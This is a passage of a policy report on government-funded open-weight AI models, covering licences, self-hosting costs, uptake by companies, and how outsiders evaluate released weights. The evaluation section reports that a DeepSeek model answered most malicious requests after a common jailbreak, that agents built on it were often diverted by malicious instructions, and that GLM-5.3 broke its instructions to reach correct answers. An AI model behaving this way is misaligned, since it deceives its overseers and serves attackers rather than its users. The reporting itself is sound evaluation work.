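The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), which develops Falcon, belongs to the Abu Dhabi government, so it could choose its own licence terms, and it changed them repeatedly. In May 2023 it published the 40-billion-parameter Falcon 40B under a licence that required companies to pay 10 per cent of any revenue above $1 million that they earned from the model. Within days it replaced that licence with the royalty-free Apache 2.0.

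That September TII published Falcon 180B, which was more than four times as large, on tighter terms. Companies could use the model commercially for free, but needed separate permission to offer it as a hosted service. The licence also required users to follow an acceptable use policy that TII could revise later. Starting with Falcon 2 in May 2024, TII used its own licence, based on Apache 2.0 with a use policy attached. It still used its own licence for Falcon-H1R, a small model released in January 2026.

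TII introduced the royalty to recover costs and dropped it almost immediately. To collect it, TII would have had to find out who was using a file that anyone could download and how much of their revenue came from it. The hosting rule on Falcon 180B was easier to enforce, because cloud companies have to advertise the models they offer. It also applied to the companies that could best afford to pay. Under either license, a hospital or a small manufacturer could run the model on its own machines.

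A developer that releases a model under Apache 2.0 can tighten its terms only for later models, so anyone who took Falcon 40B under that license in 2023 may keep using and sharing it. A use policy that the developer can revise protects users less, since the developer may forbid a use after a company has built a product that depends on it. TII also published a 600-billion-token sample of the filtered web text it used for training, which brought Falcon closer to being fully open than most of its contemporaries.

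### India and Portugal

India backs both a start-up and a university consortium. Both showed models at the February 2026 AI summit in Delhi, as CNAS notes. India now has 11 sovereign AI projects, more than any other country.

In April 2025 the Indian government chose Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, to train a national model from scratch. It gave Sarvam access to 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips through the IndiaAI Mission, which has a total budget of about 103 billion rupees. Sarvam presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters at the summit and published the weights under Apache 2.0 in March. Sarvam also sells its own AI services, so like SK Telecom it gave competitors something it might have sold, though it kept the advantage of knowing the models better than anyone else.

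The Indian Institute of Technology in Bombay leads the consortium, BharatGen. India's science department gave it 2.35 billion rupees, and the IndiaAI Mission later promised about 9.9 billion more. Its Param2 model has 17 billion parameters and covers India's 22 official languages. BharatGen has no large commercial business to protect, and university researchers normally get credit by publishing, so its openness is easier to explain than Sarvam's.

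Portugal launched the language model Amália on 2 July 2026. Portuguese universities built it with about €5.5 million from the EU's pandemic recovery fund. The government wanted a model that writes European Portuguese because most Portuguese text on the internet is Brazilian. Jungco (2026) describes it in *Portugal Launches ‘Amália,’ an Open-Source AI Model Built for European Portuguese* as the country's first open-source model of this kind, but that label does not specify Amália's exact release terms.

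Portugal's budget of €5.5 million is too small to train a rival to GPT-5. The project has the narrower purpose of building a model of European Portuguese, and this favours open release. Portugal has about ten million people, so a company selling access to such a model would have a small market. A school publisher or a court is more likely to try the model if it can download it for free.

### The models that stayed closed

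Two of the three clearly closed projects in the January count serve government offices. Oman built Moein for internal government use, and Vietnam's model was an administrative pilot by Viettel, a telecoms group owned by the defence ministry. The third, Brazil's SoberanIA, was closed at launch, but its developers may publish it later. These uses suggest some reasons for keeping models private, but three cases are too few for a pattern, and Consensus Drift does not record the developers' reasons.

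One reason not to publish the weights is that the developers would have gained little from it. If the only intended users are civil servants in Muscat, the government can reach all of them by installing the model on its own servers.

Confidential training data is a stronger reason to withhold weights. If a ministry fine-tunes a model to draft replies using 50,000 complaint letters, the model may memorise parts of them. If the ministry publishes the weights, anyone can run the model on a private computer, prompt it thousands of times with the opening words of a typical complaint, and see whether a name and address follow. Nobody would notice the attempts. If the model stays on the ministry's servers, officials can limit who uses it, log requests and block answers that contain personal details. The Swiss team needed a special training method to suppress memorisation even of text from the open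 web, and a small failure would do more harm with confidential letters.

Confidential files justify withholding a model adapted to them, but only rarely the base model. A ministry could publish the general model and keep private only the version trained on its letters. Anyone can download Apertus, for example, while the Canton of Ticino runs its own translation service in-house. A ministry could also leave the letters out of training and supply the relevant ones with each request, so that the weights contain none of them.

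Another reason to keep a pilot model closed for a while is that staff are still finding its faults, and a government cannot take back a model once it is public. If it waits, it can still release the model later. But temporary arrangements tend to last, and once a pilot has become a working service, nobody in the office may have a reason to reconsider releasing the model.

### Should publicly funded models be public?

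Free-software campaigners in Europe use the slogan "public money, public code" to argue that taxpayers should be able to use, study and change the software they pay for. Applied to AI models, the argument is that taxpayers have already paid for the weights and another copy costs the developer almost nothing, so the state should not charge people again or deny them access. The low cost of copying makes this argument stronger for a model than for a hospital bed, which only one patient can use at a time.

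The case for publishing a model depends on who paid for it. Public institutions paid for nearly all of Apertus, so the case there is about as strong as it can be. Taxpayers supplied only part of the cost of A.X K1. They can fairly claim something in return, but not necessarily the whole model. South Korea settled the terms in advance, so companies that wanted the state's help knew that the project called for open models. This agreement is a sounder basis for expecting publication than a general principle, because the companies could have declined. Korea could make the same bargain in its frontier programme, but it would have to offer more, because companies there must match public money and have more to lose by publishing.

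The slogan also assumes that the public can use what the state publishes. The larger Apertus model needs about 70 gigabytes of memory even at one byte per parameter, which is more than an ordinary laptop has. Most Swiss taxpayers will use it only if somebody runs it for them, as Public AI does on a website where people can chat with the model. A government that kept its weights private but offered every resident a free service would arguably do more for most taxpayers than one that only published its weights. Publishing does more for the smaller group who can build on the weights, and their work may benefit everyone else.

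AI Singapore built on a model that Swiss institutions paid for, without having to give anything back. Some taxpayers may also object to foreigners benefiting in this way, but Switzerland lost nothing it could have used, and its developers counted the adaptation as a success. The objection would be stronger for a model that other countries would pay for.

A government could sell access to its model and use the income to train the next one, so that taxpayers pay less. Releasing most national models would sacrifice little income, because a customer who could buy a better model from OpenAI, or download a better Chinese one, will not pay much for one that is two years behind. Abu Dhabi gave up its royalty within days. Korea's frontier programme is a harder case. If $3.5 billion of public money buys a model that is nearly as good as the best, API sales could be substantial, and free copies run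 by other cloud companies would reduce them. The state might still gain financially from releasing the model if domestic firms used it to earn more and paid more tax. That depends on how many of them would use it only if it were free, which nobody can know before the release.

Cost recovery also doesn't address whether the model was worth building. Apertus takes up a significant share of Switzerland's public computing resources for AI, and Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads its community work, acknowledges that people disagree about the allocation. Any physicist who waited longer for time on Alps was affected too. Publishing the weights spreads the project's benefits more widely, but it does not return the computing time.

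Security limits the principle even for those who accept it. Taxpayers also fund weapons research and medical records databases, and few expect either to be public. The security objection is weak for Apertus or Amália, because a model that trails the leaders adds little to what an attacker can already get, but it grows stronger as national models improve. Bae said that South Korea needs the frontier programme partly to respond to cybersecurity threats. A model that can find weaknesses in a Korean bank's software would also help someone rob the bank. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected defenders for this reason, and South Korea would face the same choice with a model of that quality, regardless of who paid for it.

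Copyright mostly affects how much a developer can publish beyond the weights. A state could buy a licence to train on a newspaper's archive, but the newspaper would be unlikely to let it republish the archive, so the project could release its weights and perhaps its code, but not all of its data. To keep everything public, it would have to leave the archive out and accept a weaker model. Switzerland took the second approach, training only on openly available text and respecting opt-outs. Damiano Binaghi of Artificialy thinks this can make a model somewhat worse than those of companies that use licensed or undisclosed data, but that it strengthens digital sovereignty.

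South Korea has set aside 800 billion won for training data in the frontier programme, and sellers of high-quality text will probably want to limit its redistribution. If so, a Korean developer could publish a model's weights but keep much of the training data private, even though taxpayers had paid for both.

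## How published weights reach domestic industry

Helping domestic companies is one of the main reasons for publishing a national model's weights. Any company in the country can download the weights, train them further on its own data, run the resulting model where it likes and sell products based on it, all without the developer's permission. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) compares public weights to roads and power grids, which serve many businesses that had no part in building them. The article was written by an employee of Reflection, an AI company that signed an open letter in favour of open weights in July, so the comparison comes from an interested party. To use the weights, a company also needs chips, data and staff.

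### From download to product

Downloading the weights takes almost no effort, but choosing a model and reading its licence take more thought. The text-only version of the smaller Apertus 1.5 model, published by andreasmartin as *apertus-v1.5-8b-text*, is about 16 gigabytes. Even A.X K1, at 519 gigabytes, would take little more than an hour to download over a one-gigabit connection.

The company then fine-tunes the model. The Swiss team's *apertus finetuning recipes* include settings for LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of extra numbers to adjust the model's behavior. LoRA runs on one chip. For larger runs, the recipes include an example that uses three machines with four chips each.

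Renting chips for LoRA training is cheap. South Korea's science ministry valued its teams' B200 chips at the equivalent of $5,000 per chip per month, or roughly $7 an hour. At that price, a day on one chip costs about $165, and a week on twelve costs about $14,000.

Good training data usually costs more. A company may have years of documents, but people who know the subject have to choose good examples and correct them. The company also needs an engineer who can tell whether the new version of the model is better than the old one, because poor examples can make it worse.

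Next, the company needs somewhere to run the model. It can use its own machines or pay a host. Because the weights are public, several hosts can offer the same model, so a customer who dislikes one host's price or privacy terms can switch to another without changing models. Swisscom put Apertus on its Swiss platform when the model came out, and the Swiss cloud company Infomaniak offers version 1.5, according to Liip, a digital agency in Zurich. The German company Hetzner began selling access to four open-weight models on 1 December 2026, according to its *Open Weight AI Models*. One of them is Kolibri 1, which the German company Aleph Alpha trained from scratch and released in October under Apache 2.0, according to *Aleph Alpha Kolibri* (Kumar, 2026).

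Finally, the company sells its product, and under Apache 2.0 it owes the model's developer no royalty. It has to pass on the licence text and mark the files it changed, but it may keep its own fine-tuned weights secret. The developer has no duty to fix anything, so the company is responsible to its customers for the model's mistakes.

### How many chips a model needs

The memory a model needs is roughly its number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. Developers often publish weights at two bytes per parameter. Users can round them to one byte or half a byte, usually with some loss of accuracy, which is called quantisation. The table gives the smallest number of chips that can hold the weights. An Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the newer Rubin has 288.

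| Model | Parameters | Bytes per parameter | Memory for the weights | H200 chips | Rubin chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5, smaller, text only | 8.05 billion | 2 | 16 GB | 1 | 1 |
| Apertus, larger | 70 billion | 2 | 140 GB | 1 | 1 |
| A.X K1 | 519 billion | 1 | 519 GB | 4 | 2 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 0.5 | 1.4 TB | 10 | 5 |

These are minimums, because the chips also have to hold the text the model is working on. The larger Apertus model fills an H200 to within a gigabyte, so in practice it needs two. The smaller one fits on a good desktop graphics card.

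Developers can design a model to need fewer chips. The South Korean company Upstage released Solar Open2, with 250 billion parameters, in July. Its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, said that some recent models need 16 B200 chips and that this one needs only two, according to *업스테이지, 독파모 2차 '솔라 오픈2' 공개…"GPU 2장으로 실무형 AI 구현* (안, 2026). This is consistent with the chips' memory. A B200 has 192 gigabytes, so two can hold 250 billion parameters at one byte each but not at two. Another Korean company, Nota AI, made a compressed version for two chips by quantising the weights and removing some of them. At $5,000 per chip per month, 16 chips cost $80,000 a month and two cost $10,000, which for many companies would decide whether they could host a model.

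### When self-hosting pays

A company that rents its own chips pays the same each month however much it uses them, while an API customer pays for every token. Self-hosting becomes cheaper above this volume:

break-even tokens per month = fixed monthly cost ÷ (API price per token − own running cost per token)

A company can run GLM 5.3 Flash, a Chinese open-weight model with 320 billion parameters, on two B200s if it stores each parameter in one byte. Renting them costs $10,000 a month at the Korean price. Part of an engineer's time adds $5,000, which is a guess and probably low for Zurich. The fixed cost is then $15,000 a month. The rent includes electricity, so the running cost per token is close to zero.

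According to the comparison site Inferse (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol costs $2 per million tokens sent to the model and $10 per million it generates. For the same quantities, Hetzner's *AI Inference API hosted in the EU* lists GLM 5.3 at €0.63 and €2.52, and the Flash version at €0.10 and €0.40. If the company sends three tokens for every one it gets back, GPT-6.1 Sol costs an average of (3 × $2 + $10) ÷ 4, or $4 per million tokens. The table treats a euro as a dollar because the exchange rate matters little beside price gaps this large.

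| API the company would stop paying for | Average price per million tokens | Break-even volume per month |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, from OpenAI | $4.00 | 3.75 billion tokens |
| GLM 5.3, from Hetzner | €1.10 | 13.6 billion tokens |
| GLM 5.3 Flash, from Hetzner | €0.18 | 86 billion tokens |

A one-page letter and a short summary of it come to about 1,000 tokens. The company would therefore have to summarise 3.75 million letters a month before its own server became cheaper than GPT-6.1 Sol, and it would save money only if the weaker model did the job well enough. It would need 86 million letters a month to beat Hetzner's price for the same model. That is about 33,000 tokens a second around the clock, which is probably more than two chips can handle. Kolibri 1, with 78 billion parameters, would fit on one chip and cut the fixed cost to $10,000, but Hetzner also charges less for it, so the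 break-even volume would still be about 82 billion tokens a month.

The saving comes from changing models. If the company sent those 3.75 billion tokens to Hetzner's GLM 5.3 Flash, it would pay about €660 instead of $15,000. A host can charge this little because it keeps its chips busy with many customers' requests, and because competitors can download the same model and undercut a high price. Most companies will therefore save money from published weights by using a host, and those that run a model themselves will usually have another reason, such as confidential data.

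### Ticino's translation service

Staff of the Canton of Ticino translate documents between Italian, German, French, Spanish, Romanian, Ukrainian and other languages. They may use online tools such as DeepL, but they have to follow data protection rules and sometimes remove personal details by hand first. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* describes how the canton's computer centre installed a translation tool on its own chips so that the documents never leave its premises.

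Artificialy, the Ticino company that built the tool, started from the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model. It fine-tuned the model in stages on increasingly selective language data, finishing with human-translated texts and human feedback. On the company's own benchmark, the model scored 90 per cent before fine-tuning and 94 per cent after. The larger Apertus model scored 92 per cent without fine-tuning, and Meta's Llama Scout scored 91.4 per cent.

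These results show that a small model can do a narrow job well, but they are weaker evidence that Apertus is better than Llama. Before fine-tuning, the small Apertus model trailed Llama Scout. EPFL gives no score for a fine-tuned Llama, which might have improved by a similar amount. Artificialy, which sells the tool, also designed the benchmark. The canton may still have chosen well, since it got a strong result from a model small enough to run cheaply.

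The canton was paying for confidentiality and for a model whose training data it considered ethical. Saving money can't have been the main attraction. EPFL says that about 100 employees would test the translation tool first. If each of them translated 50 pages every working day, they would use about 140 million tokens a month, which would cost around $840 at GPT-6.1 Sol's prices, less than the cost of an engineer's time.

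Artificialy's earlier tool for the canton already ran on an open-weight model, Mistral's Mixtral. The canton moved to Apertus partly because its training data and code are public as well. The gain from Switzerland's decision to publish Apertus is therefore the difference between the two versions of the tool, but EPFL gives no score for the Mixtral version. The public money did reach a local company, Artificialy, which now often prefers Apertus for other clients' translations, especially for sensitive documents or those in Switzerland's national languages.

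### Downloads, adaptations and working products

Apertus had passed four million downloads by September 2026, according to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026). Oleg Lavrovsky of the Apertus team knew of more than 100 adapted versions and at least 70 deployments outside the project. The last two figures are minimums, because users don't have to tell the developers what they do with the weights. There are about 57,000 downloads for each known deployment. A hospital that downloads the model once and uses it for years adds one download, while a program that fetches it every time a server starts can add thousands.

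Adapted versions are only a slightly better measure, because some are serious projects, such as MeditronFO, EPFL's framework for building medical models, while others may be students' weekend experiments. A deployment means somebody is running the model for a purpose, though it may still be a trial.

Bajour, a news website in Basel, runs Apertus locally to prepare political news for its daily newsletter. Its journalists also search years of cantonal parliament transcripts with a tool they built on the model. CSCS (2026) reports that other news organisations can get these tools through a shared publishing network. A small newsroom had little chance of training its own model, but it could build useful software on a free one.

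Other firms tried Apertus but held off on using it. Liip tested it in a search tool that answers questions from Zurich residents, and found that it did worse than commercial models on the measure Liip cares about most, whether the sources support every part of an answer. Josef Kruckenberg, who runs the agency's generative AI projects, said Liip had not yet used Apertus in client work because "we felt it wasn't ready yet". Version 1.5 did better, but he thought it was too early to say how clients might use it.

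South Korea has many more published models than Switzerland but weaker evidence that unconnected companies profit from them. By 21 October, five large developers had put 187 models on their official Hugging Face accounts, according to *中 독주 '공짜AI' 경쟁… K테크 틈새 파고든다* (이, 2026). SK Telecom's A.X K2 was downloaded 135,396 times in the 30 days to 21 September and was the only one of the four models in the second round of the government contest to pass 100,000, according to *SKT, 독파모 13만 다운로드로 확산 선도…업스테이지·모티프 순* (박, 2026).

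Most of the uses that Korean reports describe are by the developers or their affiliates. The telephone company LG Uplus uses EXAONE, which LG AI Research developed, in its consumer services, according to *독자 AI 모델, 번역·소통·차량 등 확산…산업·일상 활용 모색* (박, 2026). *독파모 그 후…네이버·NC AI·모티프, 각자의 길에서 도약한다* (남, 2026) reports that Naver, NC AI and Motif, which the ministry dropped from the contest, are applying what they learned in fields that include defence, shipbuilding and robotics. These uses benefit Korean industry and suggest that the public support was worth something. But LG could have given its sister company a private copy, and Naver can use its own model without publishing it. Nota AI's compressed version of Solar Open2 comes closer to what publication is supposed to achieve, although Nota presented it at Upstage's event, so the two companies were probably working together.

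India's national models are newer. Sarvam published its large models only in March 2026, and in December the start-up Soket AI was still building a model under a government-led programme, according to *인도도 독자 AI 키운다…세계 각국 기술 자립 속도전* (김, 2026). It's too early to expect much of an industry to have formed around either.

### What companies save with open weights

The most cited estimate comes from Frank Nagle of MIT and Daniel Yue of the Georgia Institute of Technology. From May to September 2025, they followed daily use of OpenRouter, a service that gives customers many companies' models through one interface. In *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, Eastwood reports their finding that closed models handled nearly 80 per cent of the tokens and took about 96 per cent of the revenue. Closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, against $0.23 for open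 ones.

Nagle and Yue then compared the models' performance, using benchmarks and a site where users vote for the better answer. Open models averaged 89.6 per cent of closed models' performance and usually caught up with a new closed model within 13 weeks, compared with 27 weeks a year earlier. The researchers calculated that if customers switched whenever an available open model was better than their closed one, they would save more than 70 per cent of spending on OpenRouter. They applied that share to a world market of about $35 billion to get their estimate of $25 billion a year.

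The last step is the weakest. OpenRouter handles about 1 per cent of world spending on running models, and its customers can change models more easily than most. The estimate also leaves out the cost of switching, which may exceed the saving for a company with software, tests and staff habits built around one model. Benchmarks also miss some of what customers pay for. The newsletter Interconnects argues that the best closed developers will always offer the most intelligence for a given cost, because they design the model, its tools and the servers to work together, while an open model has to work in many settings.

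Use of open-weight models on OpenRouter has grown a lot since the study. By mid-2026, they handled 69.1 per cent of the tokens there, according to Tunguz in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*. So many customers did find it worth switching to open models, or at least sending them new work. Customers still spend most of their money on closed models, which at 2025 prices would take nearly four-fifths of the spending even with 31 per cent of the tokens. Large companies have been slower to move, and the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated that three providers account for about 88 per cent of US enterprises' API use.

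Open-source software has a longer record than open weights. A European Commission study estimated that EU companies invested about €1 billion in it in 2018, and that it added between €65 billion and €95 billion to the economy. The comparison with weights is imperfect because running another copy of a free program costs a company almost nothing, while every token from a free model uses expensive chips. Much of the money a company spends on an open model goes to whoever made or rented out those chips.

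All these savings go to whoever uses the model, regardless of which country published it. A Portuguese company that replaces GPT-6.1 Sol with a Chinese open-weight model saves the same amount as a Chinese company would. The figures are good evidence that open weights are worth money to industry, but much weaker evidence that a government should pay for its own open-weight model.

### Foreign rivals and foreign models

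Once a model is public, foreign companies can use it on the same terms as domestic ones. A German company could fine-tune Apertus and compete with Artificialy for the next cantonal contract. American companies can also earn money from hosting it. When Apertus came out, Public AI arranged free access to it with help from several hosts, led by Amazon's cloud business, according to Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland*.

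Foreign companies' access to the weights matters less than it seems to for most national models. A foreign company that wants a general-purpose model has better ones to choose from, while a Swiss company has more reason to want one trained on Romansh and Swiss German. AI Singapore chose the Swiss model Apertus because it wanted to know exactly what data the developers had used, and its South-East Asian version does not compete with Swiss companies for customers. Some developers also want foreign users. 이 describes the Korean companies' releases as an attempt to gain influence by getting programmers around the world to use their models.

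Publishing a specialised model can also help foreign competitors. South Korea began work on a government-backed shipbuilding model in the first half of 2026, according to CNAS. If such a model contained Korean shipyards' know-how and the government published it, Chinese shipyards, their main competitors, would gain as much as Korean ones without having paid for it. A sensible policy might be to publish the general model and let the shipyards keep their additions private.

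Foreign models may also displace the national one at home. Chinese models are now deeply established among Korean developers, according to *중국 AI에 내준 안방…한국 이용 제한 현실로* (김, 2026), although Baidu, Tencent and MiniMax now exclude South Korea from the licences of some of their models. Apertus has the same problem in Switzerland. Damiano Binaghi of Artificialy says it is not yet as good as other open-weight models at multi-step tasks, such as comparing and booking flights. A Swiss company that wants to automate such tasks will use another model.

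Companies that choose a better foreign model lose little, since it is also free. The loss falls on the national developer and the taxpayers who funded it. A national model helps domestic industry only to the extent that it beats the best foreign model the same companies may legally download. Apertus probably does for Ticino's translations, but it doesn't for most programming work, because its larger model scores well below others of its size in programming, mathematics and reasoning on the Apertus team's own benchmarks.

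Unlike companies with popular APIs, national developers also don't see how customers use their models. Proton, a Swiss company that runs the AI assistant Lumo, will give the Apertus team some of this information by sharing feedback that its users volunteer, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026).

### Companies without engineers

Many companies could not turn downloaded weights into a product. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, points out in its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* that a leading provider's customers also get safety tools, compliance paperwork and reliable servers, none of which comes with a set of weights. A company that adopts an open-weight model has to build these itself or assemble them from several suppliers. Europe has fewer than 0.63 qualified candidates for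 each vacancy for advanced AI engineers. Only 17 per cent of its small and medium-sized companies use AI, compared with 55 per cent of large ones.

Small companies, such as dental practices, don't have to do this work themselves, however. Nagle compares the companies that serve open models to Red Hat, which built a business on supporting the free operating system Linux. Hetzner now hosts models for anyone with a credit card, and firms such as Artificialy fine-tune them. Small companies benefit if these suppliers compete with each other and pass on their savings.

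AI companies and software firms with a few good engineers can use published weights directly, while everyone else depends on having enough of those firms nearby. Chatham House notes that countries with the skills to develop AI often lack the people to deploy it. Such a country could publish an excellent model and gain little from it at home, and more computing time for training would not solve that.

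### Other ways to help domestic firms

A government that wants to help companies use AI could run a model and sell access cheaply. CSCS has started a service like this for Swiss academics, who can send requests to Apertus 1.5 on its computers. A subsidised API suits companies without engineers, but the state pays for every request. In September 2025, Public AI set aside more than 115,000 GPU hours for free access to Apertus, equal to about 160 chips running all month. At the Korean price for B200s, that would cost around $800,000, though older chips would be cheaper. If the budget ended, customers would also lose the service unless the developer had published the weights too.

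Published weights are free, but companies still have to pay for the chips to run them. Computing vouchers cover that expense and let the company choose its model. Singapore works with Amazon on such cloud credits, according to Chatham House. A voucher for $10,000 a month would cover the two B200s in the break-even example. The company can spend it on a better foreign model, which helps the company but not the national model. Much of the money may also go to an American cloud provider. Even so, a government with a decent model and a small budget would probably help its companies more by publishing the weights and funding some vouchers than by training a slightly better model.

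Licensing the weights only to domestic firms would directly address the complaint that foreigners benefit. The developer would have to check who receives the weights, and a single leaked copy would put them within reach of anyone willing to break the licence. A foreign competitor could also open a local subsidiary to qualify. In the European Union, a licence that excluded companies from other member states would probably conflict with single-market law. A domestic-only licence would also exclude harmless users such as AI Singapore, along with anything they might contribute. Still, careful companies obey such terms, so the licence would keep most large foreign firms out.

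Germany's Soofi project is testing its model, Soofi S, with industry partners first and will take feedback from the wider open-source community only after that phase ends, according to Fraunhofer IIS's *Soofi*. The partners therefore get the model some months before everyone else. Fraunhofer IIS's *Soofi announces model for industrial AI in Europe* says the project aims to provide a base on which companies and public bodies can build with their own data.

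Governments can also be customers. The Centre for Future Generations wants the EU to direct part of its roughly €2 trillion in annual public procurement to European open-weight developers, without requiring open models where closed ones are clearly better. Ticino did something similar on a small scale when it bought a tool it needed from a local company, which now has a working product built on a Swiss model to show other customers.

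## What outsiders can and cannot check in a released model

Supporters of open weights also say that publishing a model lets outsiders inspect it. How much they can inspect depends on the question and on what the developer has published. A Swiss canton can test whether a model gives worse answers in Romansh than in German. A publisher usually needs the training data to find out whether it includes the publisher's novels. If a chatbot refuses to discuss Taiwan, a school needs a copy of the weights to find out whether the refusal comes from the model itself or from a filter the company has added.

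| Question | API access only | Weights | Weights, training data and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well does the model do a task in a given language? | Yes, until the provider changes or retires the model | Yes, and others can repeat the test | Yes |
| Does a refusal come from the model or from a filter around it? | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Which internal patterns produce a behaviour? | No | Partly | Partly |
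| Was a particular book or person in the training text? | Only if the model recites it | Only if the model recites it | Yes |
| Why did the model learn a behaviour? | No | Only by guesswork | Often, by searching the data |
| What does the company do with users' text? | No | No | No |

Outsiders cannot answer the last question from any released model, because it concerns the company rather than the model. People who host the model themselves don't need to ask that question.

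### Tests that others can repeat

Downloaded weights do not change, so two laboratories that use the same settings should get nearly the same scores. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. It ran the DeepSeek weights locally instead of calling DeepSeek's API, as Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

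| What CAISI measured | DeepSeek | US models |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity tasks solved (Cybench) | 40% (V3.1) | 74% (GPT-5) |
| Software repairs completed (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% (V3.1) | 63% (GPT-5) |
| Openly malicious requests answered after a common jailbreak, a prompt that gets round refusals | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% |
| Answers that matched misleading Chinese government claims, in English | 5% (V3.1) | 2–3% |
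| The same, in Chinese | 12% (V3.1) | 2–3% |

CAISI also tested the models as agents, meaning programs that carry out tasks for a user. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on the leading US models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them.

The scores are more mixed than Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested when he said the report was clear that "American AI dominates". In the results, which CAISI later published beside those of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss completed only 43 per cent of the software repairs, fewer than DeepSeek V3.1. Anthropic's Opus 4 beat V3.1 by only seven points on the cybersecurity tasks. Readers who distrust a US agency's verdict on Chinese competitors can download the same DeepSeek weights and rerun the public benchmarks. They will be unable to rerun them on GPT-5 once OpenAI has shut it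 down.

Outside testers can also correct for a developer's choice of flattering tests. DeepSeek's own results put its V4 Pro model, released in 2026, level with American models about two months old. CAISI (2026) found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, and two of them were not public, so DeepSeek had little chance to train on their questions. One of these, PortBench, asks a model to rewrite a software tool in another programming language. V4 Pro scored 44 per cent on it, against 60 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, the two models were one point apart. Tuning V4 Pro to public tests would produce this pattern, but the model may simply be weaker at long programming tasks.

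CAISI combines the benchmarks into one score with a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and looks for the values that best fit the results under this formula, where p is the chance that the model solves the task:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then converts the abilities to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times as high. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time. The formula simplifies by assuming that one kind of ability underlies every task, whereas V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 on school mathematics competitions but fell far behind it on PortBench.

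Tests of the same released weights can give different scores, because the software around the model also affects the results. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI first reproduced two scores published by Z.ai, the Chinese company that released the model, to rule out errors in its own set-up. It stored each weight in one byte, as Z.ai seems to do for its customers. The model scored 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of writing code that exploits software flaws. Two weeks later, a joint report by CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave it 24 per cent, and neither report explains the difference.

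That joint report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), also shows what testers lose without the weights. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The two institutes tested it in between. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they could run only selected tests. They had to estimate its overall ability at cyberattacks from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so the estimate was less certain than those for other models. UK AISI planned to run its usual tests on Kimi K3 once the weights were out.

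Several testers can also examine the same published model independently. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Irregular, a private testing company, found that GLM-5.3 succeeded at multi-stage attacks. In separate tests, the model broke its instructions while reaching correct answers, according to Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A tester who checked only the final answers would have counted those runs as successes.

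### Other languages and national models

A model can behave differently in different languages. When CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking about politically sensitive subjects, its answers in Chinese agreed with about 26 per cent of the Chinese government's talking points, while its answers in English agreed with only 7 per cent. An evaluator who worked only in English would have missed most of this agreement. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 models about political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. Models from every region, including the West, sometimes refused to answer or left information out, mostly in ways that suited the provider's home audience.

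An API is enough for tests like these, as long as nobody needs to repeat them later. But a language will only be tested if someone cares about it. The UN's six official languages do not include Thai or Romansh, so Thailand and Switzerland will probably have to pay for their own tests.

Few outsiders test national models. NIST's list of recent work by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) includes no national models such as Apertus or A.X K1. CAISI has orders under President Trump's AI Action Plan to study Chinese models, and testers generally choose models they expect to be dangerous or widely used. Firms deciding whether to use Apertus, such as Liip, do much of its independent testing.

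In South Korea, publishing model weights lets outsiders check part of the government's contest. Anyone can run benchmarks on the models the teams have published and compare the results with the ministry's ranking. But outsiders cannot rerun the expert and user reviews, which together counted for more than the benchmarks. Even when weights are public, someone still has to run the tests.

### Is a refusal in the model or in the service?

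The clearest gain from having the weights is being able to compare the downloaded model with the developer's own service, and DeepSeek's R1 is the best-studied example. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how filters on the company's servers check both the prompt and the reply in DeepSeek's app, and can interrupt or overwrite a reply that touches a forbidden subject. The API has a filter too. In an audit reported in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers sent 646 politically sensitive prompts in Mandarin through the API. For some prompts, it returned an error message about risky content instead of an answer, so the researchers could not see what the model would have written.

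Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, studied the model without the service around it. China Digital Times, an independent media organisation, had archived 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet, and the researchers drew up 96 categories of sensitive topics from them. They had GPT-4o write questions about these topics and collected others from Twitter and Reddit.

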